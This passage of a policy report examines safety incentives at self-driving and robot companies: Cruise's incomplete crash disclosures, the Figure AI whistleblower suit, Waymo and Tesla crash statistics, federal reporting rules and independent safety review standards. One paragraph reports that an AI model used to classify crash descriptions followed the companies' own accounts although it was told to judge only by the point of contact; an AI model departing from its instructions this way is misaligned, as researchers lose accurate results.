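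In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The report described the crash but left out the dragging. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case in return for a $500,000 fine and continued cooperation. The admission doesn't flatly contradict Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, which dealt largely with meetings rather than the written report. But Cruise admitted to intent that its own review had not found grounds to conclude.

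Quinn Emanuel's report is good evidence about how candid Cruise was after a crash, but the firm did not examine whether Cruise's cars were safe or how the company decided to put them into service. The report therefore does not show whether safety was "the gating metric" for Cruise's expansion, as GM had told its investors it would be.

### Did the market punish Cruise?

Cruise's fines were small. The utilities commission could have imposed up to $1.5 million, and Cruise offered $75,000, according to Fortune (2024). They settled on $112,500. In September 2024, NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million over crash reports that omitted the dragging. With the criminal fine, the total came to about $2.1 million, roughly 0.02% of the more than $10 billion that GM spent on Cruise. Cruise also settled with the injured woman, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million.

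The other consequences were far more serious. Cruise lost its California permit within about three weeks and paused its driverless cars everywhere else two days later. By late January 2024, twelve people had left over the affair or in the months after it, including the chief executive and senior managers for legal affairs, government relations and safety. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business and moved Cruise's engineers to driver assistance.

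Supporters of market discipline can fairly cite what happened at Cruise as a warning that other companies will remember. Several of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs within months, which also weakens the argument that managers can collect their rewards before the damage becomes known.

However, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, not the market, started the process by ordering the cars off the road. Without that order, Cruise might have fixed the software and carried on. Much of the punishment was also for what Cruise failed to disclose. A company that studies the case closely will learn to tell regulators everything after a crash, but it may not decide to spend more on finding defects before one.

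It is also unclear whether the crash caused GM's exit. GM said that expanding the service would take too much time and money, and that competition was increasing. The crash made both problems worse by keeping Cruise off the road while Waymo grew. But Cruise was losing a lot of money before the crash, so GM might have given up anyway.

The punishment came after the injury, too late to prevent it. It can prevent later accidents only if managers at other companies expect the same treatment and recognise that their own product has a similar flaw. The threat of punishment could hardly have deterred Cruise's managers from using a rule whose danger they had not noticed.

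### The lawsuit against Figure AI

In September 2025, investors valued Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, at $39 billion, about 15 times as much as in early 2024. That month, the company fired Robert Gruendel, its head of product safety. He sued in a federal court in California on 21 November, claiming that Figure fired him for raising safety concerns.

Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Gruendel, in his complaint, says Figure rejected several of his concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly. He also says he found in his first week that Figure had "no formal safety procedures" and no system for reporting incidents, according to Gizmodo. If this is true, Figure was much like Uber's self-driving group in 2018, although it had at least hired someone to be responsible for safety.

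According to Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, the complaint claims that the Figure 02 robot produced more than enough force in tests to fracture a human skull. Gruendel also says he told the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, that a robot had gashed a steel refrigerator door. The complaint, as quoted by Newsio, says the gash was a quarter of an inch (about 6 millimetres) deep. A company blog post, *Figure AI's Robot Cover-Up*, says three-quarters of an inch, but the complaint's own words are better evidence.

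These claims would not by themselves prove that Figure was careless. Many factory robots are strong enough to kill, and their owners protect workers with barriers. The important questions are whether Figure let people work near a robot that could hit them that hard, and what it intended to change before selling robots for homes. How badly a force measured in a test would injure someone also depends on which part of the body the robot hits and how small the area of contact is, which is why robot safety standards set different limits for different parts of the body.

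Gruendel's most serious claim for investors is that Figure's leaders told him to prepare a safety plan for potential investors, then gutted it shortly after a major funding round closed. If Figure needed the plan to raise money, at least some investors cared about safety, as defenders of market incentives would expect. But those investors would have had the most influence before they paid, and Figure could have dropped the plan once it had their money.

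There may be an innocent explanation, since companies often revise plans when engineers discover that a measure is impractical or that a cheaper one works as well. The timing looks suspicious, but no one could tell whether Figure had misled anyone without seeing the successive drafts and the reasons given for each change.

*Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports Gruendel's claim that Figure dismissed him days after his most direct written complaints. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance, denies his allegations and promises to discredit them in court. Retaliation would explain the timing, but Gruendel could also have begun putting his concerns in writing because he expected to be dismissed. He has a conflict of interest too, because he would gain financially from winning, but he may still be right, which is partly why laws protect whistleblowers.

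Much of Gruendel's account should be possible to check. If it is accurate, Figure ought to have force measurements, a damaged refrigerator door, several versions of the plan and records of his performance. A trial can make such evidence public, as one did when the family of Naibel Benavides sued Tesla over a fatal crash and won. A settlement might keep it private, and then the public would never learn which side was right.

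### Where safety sat and who could stop the product

At Uber, the person responsible for safety also ran the testing. Cruise had managers responsible for safety before the crash, but created the role of chief safety officer only afterwards. Figure had a separate head of product safety, but by his account he had to persuade the chief executive and chief engineer, and he failed. Creating a safety post therefore achieves little unless its holder can delay a product or appeal to someone outside the management team.

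GM, Cruise's parent company, might have provided such a check. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, sat on Cruise's board with other GM executives, and The Autopian asks why Quinn Emanuel's investigation did not hold the board responsible for the leaders it had appointed. Quinn Emanuel observed that Cruise largely operated independently of GM. The firm was also working for GM, so it had little reason to examine the board's responsibility.

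Uber put its software into another company's cars, a carmaker owned most of Cruise, and Figure makes both the robot and its AI. Serious problems, proven or alleged, arose under all three arrangements.

In all three cases, outsiders learned about the problems partly by luck. Uber's design choices became public because someone died and federal investigators obtained the car's data. Cruise controlled the crucial evidence, a video, and the department that could suspend its permit heard about the dragging from another agency. The allegations about Figure became public because an employee, Gruendel, sued, and without the lawsuit the public might never have heard about the refrigerator.

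Although police and firefighters came to the scene in San Francisco, the motor vehicle department still took three weeks to act on a full account of what happened.

### What three failures cannot show

This section covers these companies because something went wrong, or because someone says it did, so their cases cannot show how often companies with similar incentives behave well.

Suppose 20 companies are under heavy pressure to launch, and three of them have a serious accident. Investigators who study those three will find pressure every time, but they would have found it at the other 17 too, so its presence doesn't show that it caused the accidents. To learn whether pressure makes accidents more likely, they would also need to study companies under less of it, and to compare companies that have driven similar distances.

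In January 2019, 62 developers had permission to test self-driving cars in California with a human operator on board. Most have never been the subject of an investigation like Uber's, although many drove too little for a clean record to show that they were safe. Some also accepted more oversight than the law required. By 2019, all six companies testing in Pennsylvania had joined the state's voluntary permit scheme and were using two people in each car. They chose this more cautious option despite commercial pressure, perhaps because the scheme gave them useful official approval or because Herzberg's death had frightened them.

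Looking only at known cases can also hide bad behaviour. An unsafe company may avoid accidents for years by luck, particularly if it has only a few machines, and its employees may keep quiet. The number of known failures is therefore a poor guide to how common unsafe behaviour is, and may overstate or understate it.

Investigators who know the outcome may also judge a decision more harshly than they would have on the day it was made. The engineers who chose a one-second delay in braking were weighing a rare danger against frequent false alarms, which can themselves cause crashes, but the delay looks reckless after a death.

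The cases are better evidence of how safeguards fail. Uber lost several protections against the same danger for separate reasons, some technical and one related to the pace of testing, and nobody was responsible for considering them together. At Cruise, more than 100 people knew an essential fact, but none of those in the briefings said it aloud to regulators. Neither failure required anyone to decide that a faster launch justified an injury.

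## What crash data show and who controls the data

Individual accidents can show how safeguards fail, but measuring how often a company's vehicles hurt people requires a crash rate, which is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. American companies must report many of their crashes to the federal government, but they are allowed to keep their mileage secret. Waymo publishes its mileage for each city, so outsiders know much more about the safety of its robotaxis than about any other company's.

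### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety website, Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars had with the number it would expect from human drivers driving the same distance in the same places.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
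|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

The ranges include chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes but not uncertainty in the human figures, so they are a little too narrow. Widening them by any plausible amount would still not bring them near zero.

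The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. They had two injury crashes that involved no other road user, compared with an expected 72. The reduction was only 48% for rear-end crashes, which made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, including those a car can do little to prevent, such as being hit from behind while waiting at a red light.

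Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police crash reports and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven little. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. Finally, they raise the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes.

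That last step favors Waymo by raising the human rate from about 2.6 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Without it, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower than the human rate. The figures for airbags and serious injuries don't include this correction.

The latest peer-reviewed version that Waymo cites, published in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. It reports 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. All six authors, led by Kristofer Kusano, worked for Waymo. Peer reviewers can judge a method, but they rarely check whether a company's records are complete.

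### What outsiders found

Swiss Re, which sells insurance to other insurers, worked with Waymo on a study that counted compensation claims for damage or injury instead of crashes. Claims indicate fault better than crash counts do, because people mostly claim against a driver they blame. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo had 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with human drivers in cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, it had 86% and 90% fewer, so the age of the cars explains very little of Waymo's advantage.

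An insurer has good reason to measure risk accurately, since it loses money when it guesses too low. But the study was not fully independent. Two of the six people who wrote an earlier version, which covered 3.8 million miles, also wrote Waymo's own peer-reviewed paper. The earlier version has passed peer review, but Waymo's website lists the larger study as still under review.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each crash in federal reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. Only 22% of the crashes met or possibly met this standard. The rest were mostly too minor to appear in the police records the researchers used for human drivers.

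Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met the standard in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a range of roughly 60% to 76% after allowing for chance in the 64 crashes. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure, though the researchers worked separately and counted differently.

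The results for individual cities agree less well. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crash, and Waymo's benchmark gives extra weight to the busiest parts of the city, which probably accounts for some of the gap. For readers who distrust that weighting, the overall result is more trustworthy than the San Francisco one.

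IIHS still relied on Waymo for the mileage. But the 68% difference would disappear only if Waymo had driven about 16 million miles while reporting 50 million. An error that large would be hard to hide from regulators, and making it deliberately would be very risky for a company that needs permits.

### Objections to the comparison

Many of Waymo's crashes happen when the car is empty, so no one inside can be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that the car was empty in 52% of driverless crashes in the federal files. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 14% of those with an empty robotaxi, 44% of those with an occupied one, and 66% of similar crashes between human drivers. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between robotaxi crashes and those between human drivers.

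Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside. Since crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82%, as much as injury crashes did, empty cars can't explain most of the improvement. Jang's calculation also concerns the severity of crashes, while most of Waymo's advantage comes from having fewer of them. Still, injuries avoided because a car is empty are not a result of better driving, and a busier service with fewer empty trips would lose part of that benefit.

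A second worry is that robotaxis brake abruptly and cause other drivers to rear-end them. Uber's test cars had a suspicious number of such crashes before 2018. But Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven cars, and that Waymo's cars rear-ended the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did.

It is harder to decide which human drivers to compare robotaxis with. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted people, which is appropriate for judging whether robotaxis make today's roads safer, but someone choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver needs a different comparison. In 2024, Brookings described a San Francisco study that found Waymo's crash rate was only slightly below that of human Uber drivers, though Waymo had driven few miles by then. Waymo says no public data are good enough to repeat such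 a comparison across many types of crash.

The results also apply only to the conditions in which Waymo drives. Its benchmark excludes freeways, and its cities get little or no snow. Quartz (2026) mentions analysts' concern that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

The most important limit of Waymo's crash data for a release decision may be that they combine all its software versions. If Waymo installed an update next week that was twice as dangerous as the previous version, an average that includes 271 million earlier miles would hardly change. Waymo acknowledges that its crash statistics do not establish whether a release is safe enough, and says it uses its safety case to decide that beforehand. Its good record is evidence that this process has worked so far, but the public sees the results only after a release.

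### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

None of these studies shows that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, because deaths are too rare. If a fleet's true death rate is *r* per mile, the chance that it will drive *N* miles without a death is about e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when *rN* reaches about 3. So if a fleet has driven *N* miles without a death, its true rate is, with 95% confidence, at most about 3/*N*.

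| Miles without a death | Highest plausible rate per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 300 |
| 10 million | 30 |
| 100 million | 3 |
| 250 million | 1.2 |

A fleet that has driven 10 million miles without a death could therefore still be 22 times as deadly as ordinary American traffic, which has 1.35 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same formula, it would take 220 million death-free miles to show that the fleet is no deadlier than that traffic, or 250 million if the human rate were 1.2. One death would raise the 220 million to about 350 million.

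Even over that distance, a good system would often fail the test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average in 220 million miles, so it would pass only 5% of the time. A fleet five times safer would pass a little more than half the time.

Waymo has driven more than 250 million miles but says that is still too few to test deaths separately in the areas where it operates. The national death rate is a poor benchmark because it includes country roads and freeways. A stricter benchmark would require even more driving. Koopman, quoted by Brookings, estimates that unimpaired Americans drive about 200 million miles per death, and that a fleet would need to drive 600 million miles without a death to show it matches that rate.

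Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can measure changes in them sooner. But fewer injuries do not guarantee fewer deaths. A system could avoid thousands of ordinary collisions and still have one rare fault that kills people at high speed. Waymo's reduction in serious injuries suggests that such a fault is less likely, though the reduction is based on only three crashes.

### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

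Tesla calls its most advanced driver assistance system Full Self-Driving (Supervised). According to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), Tesla told shareholders in December 2026 that cars using the system had one-ninth as many major collisions per mile as the American average and one-seventh as many minor ones. Tesla also said their collision rate away from highways was one-sixth of the average. Because a human was supervising, these figures can't show how safely the software would drive alone.

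Tesla's comparison with the average American driver is also uneven. Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet* explains that Tesla counts a collision as major if an airbag or a similar restraint fires. For the national average, Tesla uses a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger car was towed. A crash can disable a car without firing an airbag, so the national figure includes some milder crashes that Tesla's figure leaves out, which makes Tesla look better.

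Road type matters because people crash less per mile on highways than in towns. Suppose drivers have one major crash per million highway miles and three per million town miles, and that a driving system is as safe as they are on both. If highways account for 40% of the miles people drive without the system but 80% of the miles they drive with it, the system will appear 36% safer. Tesla reduces this problem by giving separate figures for the two kinds of road. But the federal data don't divide crashes this way, so Tesla splits the national average using the pattern among its own manually driven cars. If Tesla owners differ from other drivers in where they crash, the split will be wrong.

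Tesla owners differ from the average driver in age and income, and their cars are newer than most. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* tried to correct one manufacturer's published crash rates for driver age and road type. The road-type data had to come from a separate driving study of the same model because the manufacturer had published so little.

Tesla also compares cars using the software with Teslas that people drive themselves, which it considers a more direct comparison. This removes the differences between makes of car, but drivers still choose when to switch the software on, and may drive manually in a snowstorm or a confusing car park. Tesla counts a crash against the software if it was active at any time in the five seconds before impact, so handing over control at the last moment doesn't exclude the crash. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't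 correct for difficult miles that the software never drove.

Tesla gives no injury rates for this driving. It says it collects the data automatically from its cars and does not check what happened to the people involved. It also says that airbag deployment is a reliable guide to how severe a crash was. That may be true for people inside the car, but a car can kill a pedestrian without deploying an airbag.

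A critic writing as Motorhead (2026) calculated in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that federal reports for January to September 2026 included 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in which airbags fired. The number had grown by about 170% in a year, faster than the miles driven. But the share of those miles driven away from highways also rose, from 36% to 42%, which alone would have increased crashes. The trend deserves attention, but it does not establish the title's claim, because a crash rate can rise and still be lower than that of human drivers.

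### What is known about Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxis are the fairer comparison with Waymo, since both drive without supervision. Their mileage has grown quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Total driverless miles |
|---|---|
| 22 July | 380,000 |
| 3 September | 1 million |
| 18 October | 3.1 million |
| 2 December | 10 million |

The first figure comes from *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026), the second from *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026), and the third from *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (DoNews, 2026). If all four figures measure the same thing, the fleet drove about 47,000 miles a day between early September and mid-October and about 150,000 a day afterwards. A service that was adding cars and cities could grow that much. But Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous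 Miles*, points out that Tesla did not explain whether the last figure includes supervised driving or testing.

Tesla published its first safety report on the service in October 2026. It covers 22 January to 18 October and lists no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. DoNews reports that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over the same distance. If that estimate is right, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of having none. The record is therefore good evidence that the robotaxis injure people less often than human drivers do, and it suggests their rate is at most about a third of the human rate.

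That conclusion depends on the figure of nine, which comes from Tesla. The service ran from 6 a.m. to midnight, and people crash more often late at night, so a fair benchmark would leave out the hours when the service didn't run. The report also covers less than a third of the 10 million miles. Nobody outside Tesla has yet studied its cars the way IIHS studied Waymo's.

Crash counts also depend on which cars are included. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that the Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months after launch. Four happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less. People reported injuries in two others, but those cars had test drivers in them, so a count of injuries in the robotaxi service can leave them out. Excluding them is reasonable when measuring driverless cars, but would be misleading when measuring the safety of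 the whole programme.

Less favourable figures about Tesla need the same scrutiny. In February, Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by the news site Electrek that Tesla's robotaxis had crashed once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as Tesla says human drivers do. That is about 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, and some were bumps at 1 or 2 mph that few people would report. If 22% of the crashes were serious enough to report to the police, the share IIHS found among other companies' robotaxis, the rate would be about 3.9 per million miles. That is close to the human rate of 4.06 and three times Waymo's, but it is based on only about three crashes.

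### The federal crash-reporting order

Almost all these independent estimates depend on a 2021 order that requires companies to report crashes to NHTSA. Companies must report any automated-driving crash in which an airbag fires or someone alleges an injury. Until 2025, they also had to report trivial damage, such as a scraped underside from turning into a car park.

NHTSA amended the order in 2025 so that companies no longer have to report minor property damage. IIHS says the threshold is now closer to the one for human drivers, who in many states must report damage above about $1,000. This makes comparisons easier, but it also removes from the data some of the small collisions that might reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. The amended form also briefly left out the postcode of each crash, which NHTSA restored in September 2025. NHTSA was still publishing new data under the order in November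 2026.

Companies can keep important details about crashes from the public. *Building Trust Through Transparency* (Fung, Kilander and Shannon, 2026), a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, lists three that a company can classify as confidential business information: the software in use, the driving conditions, and the plain-language description of the crash. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a rival could learn from a detailed account of another company's software. But without the descriptions, Teoh and colleagues could not have told a scratched bumper from a crash that the police would record. NHTSA can demand more information, as it can in its inquiries into Tesla's robotaxis, but the public may never see it.

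When companies do publish a description of a crash, they write it themselves. Jang had an AI model read the descriptions and work out which vehicle had hit the other. Separate data on where the cars touched showed that the robotaxi hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the text. The model may have made mistakes, but it tended to follow the company's account even though it was instructed to judge only by the point of contact. Of the descriptions of 112 crashes in which an airbag fired, at least 20 didn't mention the airbag.

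Companies fill in the driver field on crash reports differently. Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who searched the data from 2021 to 2024 only for "none" would have found 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company, and might have concluded that Cruise's driverless cars never crashed.

Most importantly, the order does not require companies to report mileage, so IIHS could not say whether Zoox's ten police-reportable crashes were a good record or a terrible one. Waymo publishes its mileage by city and a list linking its crashes to the federal reports, so anyone can repeat its calculations. Tesla's crash reports had become more detailed by mid-2026, according to *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record* by BASENOR, a shop that sells Tesla accessories. State rules do not fill the gap. California requires a report within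 ten days of any collision, but Texas, where Tesla launched its robotaxis, mostly relies on a box that police tick on the crash form.

### What the contrast says about incentives

Waymo's record is strong evidence that a company with money at stake can make a safe product. Waymo wants to sell more rides, judges its own safety and decides when to launch, yet its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. Publishing crash data also serves its commercial interests, since good figures help persuade passengers and city governments. Competition may have prompted Tesla to publish more too, because it released its more detailed statistics on supervised driving after one of Waymo's chief executives called on competitors to do so.

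Voluntary publication of crash data is less reassuring as a safeguard, because a company benefits from publishing while its results are good and can stop when they get worse, which is when the public would most need the data. If only the safest companies publish, their average will make the industry look safer than it is.

The difference in safety between Waymo and Tesla can't be attributed to Tesla building its own cars, because the companies differ in too many other ways. Waymo's cars use laser scanners and radar as well as cameras, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in one city in 2020 and took four years to reach its fourth, partly under California's permit system. Tesla's robotaxis were in eight cities in Texas and Florida by December 2026, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026). Tesla's share price depends much more on autonomy than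 Alphabet's does. The size of the difference in safety is also uncertain, because nobody has measured the two fleets in the same way.

Cruise is a more useful comparison because, like Waymo, it ran robotaxis in San Francisco under California's rules, using cars from an established manufacturer. The study Brookings described found a considerably higher crash rate at Cruise. Those early results were tentative, but they suggest that two companies with similar incentives, in the same city and under the same regulator, can differ widely in safety. Zoox could help test the effect of integration because it makes its own vehicle and, like Waymo, belongs to a large company, but it would first have to publish its mileage.

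### Injury data for humanoid robots

The crash-reporting order covers vehicles, so it does not cover injuries caused by humanoid robots. Tesla's Optimus has no safety record among customers yet, because none have received one. Musk expects the first deliveries outside the company around the end of 2027. American employers must record serious workplace injuries, but those records do not include how many hours people spent near a humanoid. Those hours are needed to calculate an injury rate, just as miles driven are needed to calculate a crash rate.

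The human benchmark is also harder to define for humanoid robots. A robotaxi replaces a driver, and the authorities already know how often human drivers crash. A humanoid that carries boxes might replace a worker who sometimes injures a colleague by dropping one, but a humanoid that helps an old woman out of bed could injure her in ways that depend on her health and the task. Makers would have to agree on which incidents to count before anyone could compare their safety records. While their fleets are small, they would also have to count falls and near misses, because a company with a few hundred robots could go years without a death and still learn almost nothing about how safe they are.

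## Separating safety decisions from sales: reviewers, boards and company break-ups

Crash data become available only after a product is released, and for humanoid robots there are hardly any. Until then, the public's protection depends on who decides whether to release the product and what that person gains by approving it. Proposals for moving the decision away from the people who profit range from having a colleague check the work to breaking up the company. A weak arrangement can look much like a strong one from outside, so it helps to ask who can stop a release and who pays them.

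### Reviewers inside the company

The car industry already has rules about who may check whose work. ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, calls for a review of the main safety documents before production begins. 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)* explains the standard's four levels of reviewer independence.

| Level | Who carries out the review |
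|---|---|
| I0 | The review is only advisable, but if it happens, someone other than the author does it |
| I1 | Someone other than the author must do it |
| I2 | Someone from another team, who has a different direct superior |
| I3 | Someone from another department or organisation, independent in management, resources and the authority to release |

The greater the danger from a failure, the more independent the reviewer must be. The highest risk class, which covers failures such as a sudden loss of steering at speed, requires level I3 independence for the overall safety assessment.

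Koopman objects that these levels assume a traditionally run car company and do not allow for trouble in its senior management. In his example, the reviewer's boss is the head of engineering, who earns a bonus for launching on time. If the programmers report to a team leader instead, they and the reviewer have different direct superiors, so the review might satisfy I2 on paper. The company could reach I3 by moving the reviewer to a safety department with its own budget, but that department would probably still report to the chief executive, who in the example will be fired if the launch is late.

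Koopman therefore defines independence by competence and incentives instead of by position in the company. Reviewers must be technically able to do the review and have "no substantive incentives to stating a particular outcome" beyond their professional duty. Competence is required because a company that wants an approval could otherwise appoint someone who won't find the problems. A panel of experienced operations managers, for example, may know too little about machine learning to challenge a confident explanation of why a neural network missed a pedestrian.

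The condition about incentives is harder to meet. It covers friendship with the engineers as well as money, and a reviewer who owns many company shares could fail it. Read strictly, it would exclude many employees of any company that pays its staff partly in shares, as Tesla does. A company could come closer to meeting it by paying its safety reviewers only in cash and giving them contracts that management can't end early.

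American law does not require carmakers to follow ISO 26262, a safety standard for car electronics. But the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, notes that most contracts with suppliers of car electronics do require compliance. A carmaker that writes its own software has no such customer to insist on a review.

### UL 4600

In April 2020, Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards body, issued UL 4600, a standard specifically for autonomous vehicles. It lists what a safety case should cover and how the company should have the case assessed. Koopman was one of its main contributors, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

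The development team assesses its own safety case before an independent assessor examines it. Under the first edition, the assessor mainly checked that the argument was complete and that each claim led to its evidence. *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2 (2022)* explains that the assessor must now also examine whether the technical content is acceptable. This matters because a complete, well-organised safety case can still rest on a poor test.

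The assessor may be an employee, but Koopman says UL 4600 requires assessors to disclose possible conflicts of interest and show why they are competent. They must not have worked on the design, and their management chain must be sufficiently separate from the designers'. For systems that could kill someone, an outside organisation must also accredit the assessor as independent. Consultants who helped a company prepare for its assessment cannot carry it out.

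These rules are stricter than ISO 26262's, but UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria, no acceptable level of risk and no requirements for ethical release decisions, according to UL Standards & Engagement, which now publishes it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the company writing the safety case has to define what "safe" means. One company might promise a car that crashes no more often than the average driver, and another might promise a car that matches a sober, attentive driver. An assessor could approve both arguments, even though the first car might be much more dangerous.

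The public may not learn much either. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide to the first edition, says the assessor's report states how far the company has met the standard without revealing the safety case itself. UL 4600 is also voluntary in the United States. In *Debunking AV Industry Positions on Standards and Regulations*, Koopman accuses self-driving companies of trying to avoid both regulation and their own industry's safety standards.

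A good safety assessment does little if managers can ignore it. Koopman asks whether the company writes down the assessor's opinion or keeps it verbal to avoid a paper trail, and whether a negative opinion blocks the release or is treated as a suggestion. He argues that if investors and directors insist on a positive assessment before any launch, managers desperate to meet a deadline will have to put their effort into passing it. They might pass by making the car safer or by finding a more agreeable assessor, so rules on independence and the power to block a release are both needed.

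### Outside reviewers chosen by the company

Some companies have gone further than UL 4600 requires and brought in outside reviewers. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors read Waymo's policies, interviewed its staff and confirmed that its methods for making claims, choosing evidence and managing the process followed an industry consortium's guidance and an ISO standard. Such an audit could catch a company that breaks its own rules, but approving the process does not show that the cars are safe enough to release.

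Edge Case, a safety consultancy in Pittsburgh, also reviewed the content of a safety case. Its client, Aurora, develops a self-driving system for trucks and was already expanding its driverless network when it hired Edge Case in early 2026. Over three months, the reviewers examined the structure of the whole safety case and checked a sample of its claims against the evidence. They chose the sample themselves, so Aurora could not steer them towards its strongest claims. They concluded that the safety case was well structured, consistent with industry practice and kept up to date.

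Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, is a director of Edge Case, and an earlier list of safety advisers published by Aurora includes an engineer from Edge Case Research, the consultancy's former name. Edge Case says that Urmson does not help choose projects or influence reports. It disclosed his directorship in its own announcement, which is the sort of openness UL 4600 asks for, but a reviewer still has a reason to please a director's company. Koopman was at Edge Case Research when he worked on UL 4600. Few people understand the safety of self-driving vehicles well enough to review it, so reviewers without ties to the industry may be hard to find.

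Neither TÜV SÜD nor Edge Case had any announced power to stop a release. Torc, another truck developer, says a third party also assesses its safety case. The published verdicts on Waymo and Aurora are all favourable. This may be because both companies are careful, but companies can also withhold critical reports. None of these reviews is known to have used the random assignment or central payment that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful.

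*Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (2020) proposes a process that would divide the roles more clearly. The company would apply to deploy a vehicle, an assessor independent of both the company and the government would test it, and a public authority would decide whether to approve it. The assessor would only report results, so the company would have no reason to press it for approval, though it might still press for better results.

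### Advisory boards and executive committees

Aurora also has two safety boards with similar names. It set up one of them, the Safety Advisory Board, in 2021. The members are outsiders who meet the company every month, including a former head of NHTSA and a former president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) says they offer an outside perspective and doesn't mention any power to block a launch.

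Koopman suggests that journalists ask whether a company's advisory board has an absolute veto until it is satisfied about safety. He thinks a board without a veto can still be useful, but probably can't replace an independent assessment. He also recommends checking whether review boards lack any essential expertise. Aurora's five advisers come from insurance research, aviation, trucking and government, and their listed careers include no work on AI.

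The Safety Review Board, by contrast, decides when to launch, and its members are Aurora's own senior leaders. Before driverless trucks enter service in new conditions, they review the safety case, the test results and the readiness of the people who will run the service. They can demand more work before they sign off. If a test fails, they can have the risk removed or reduced, or accept it.

The heads of software, hardware and operations sit on this board, so some of the people judging the product also built it. Aurora says its release process also considers business and legal risks. The arrangement has advantages because these managers know the system well and can't easily say later that safety was someone else's job, but everyone who can stop a launch still works for the company that wants it to go ahead.

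### A committee with a duty to ignore profit

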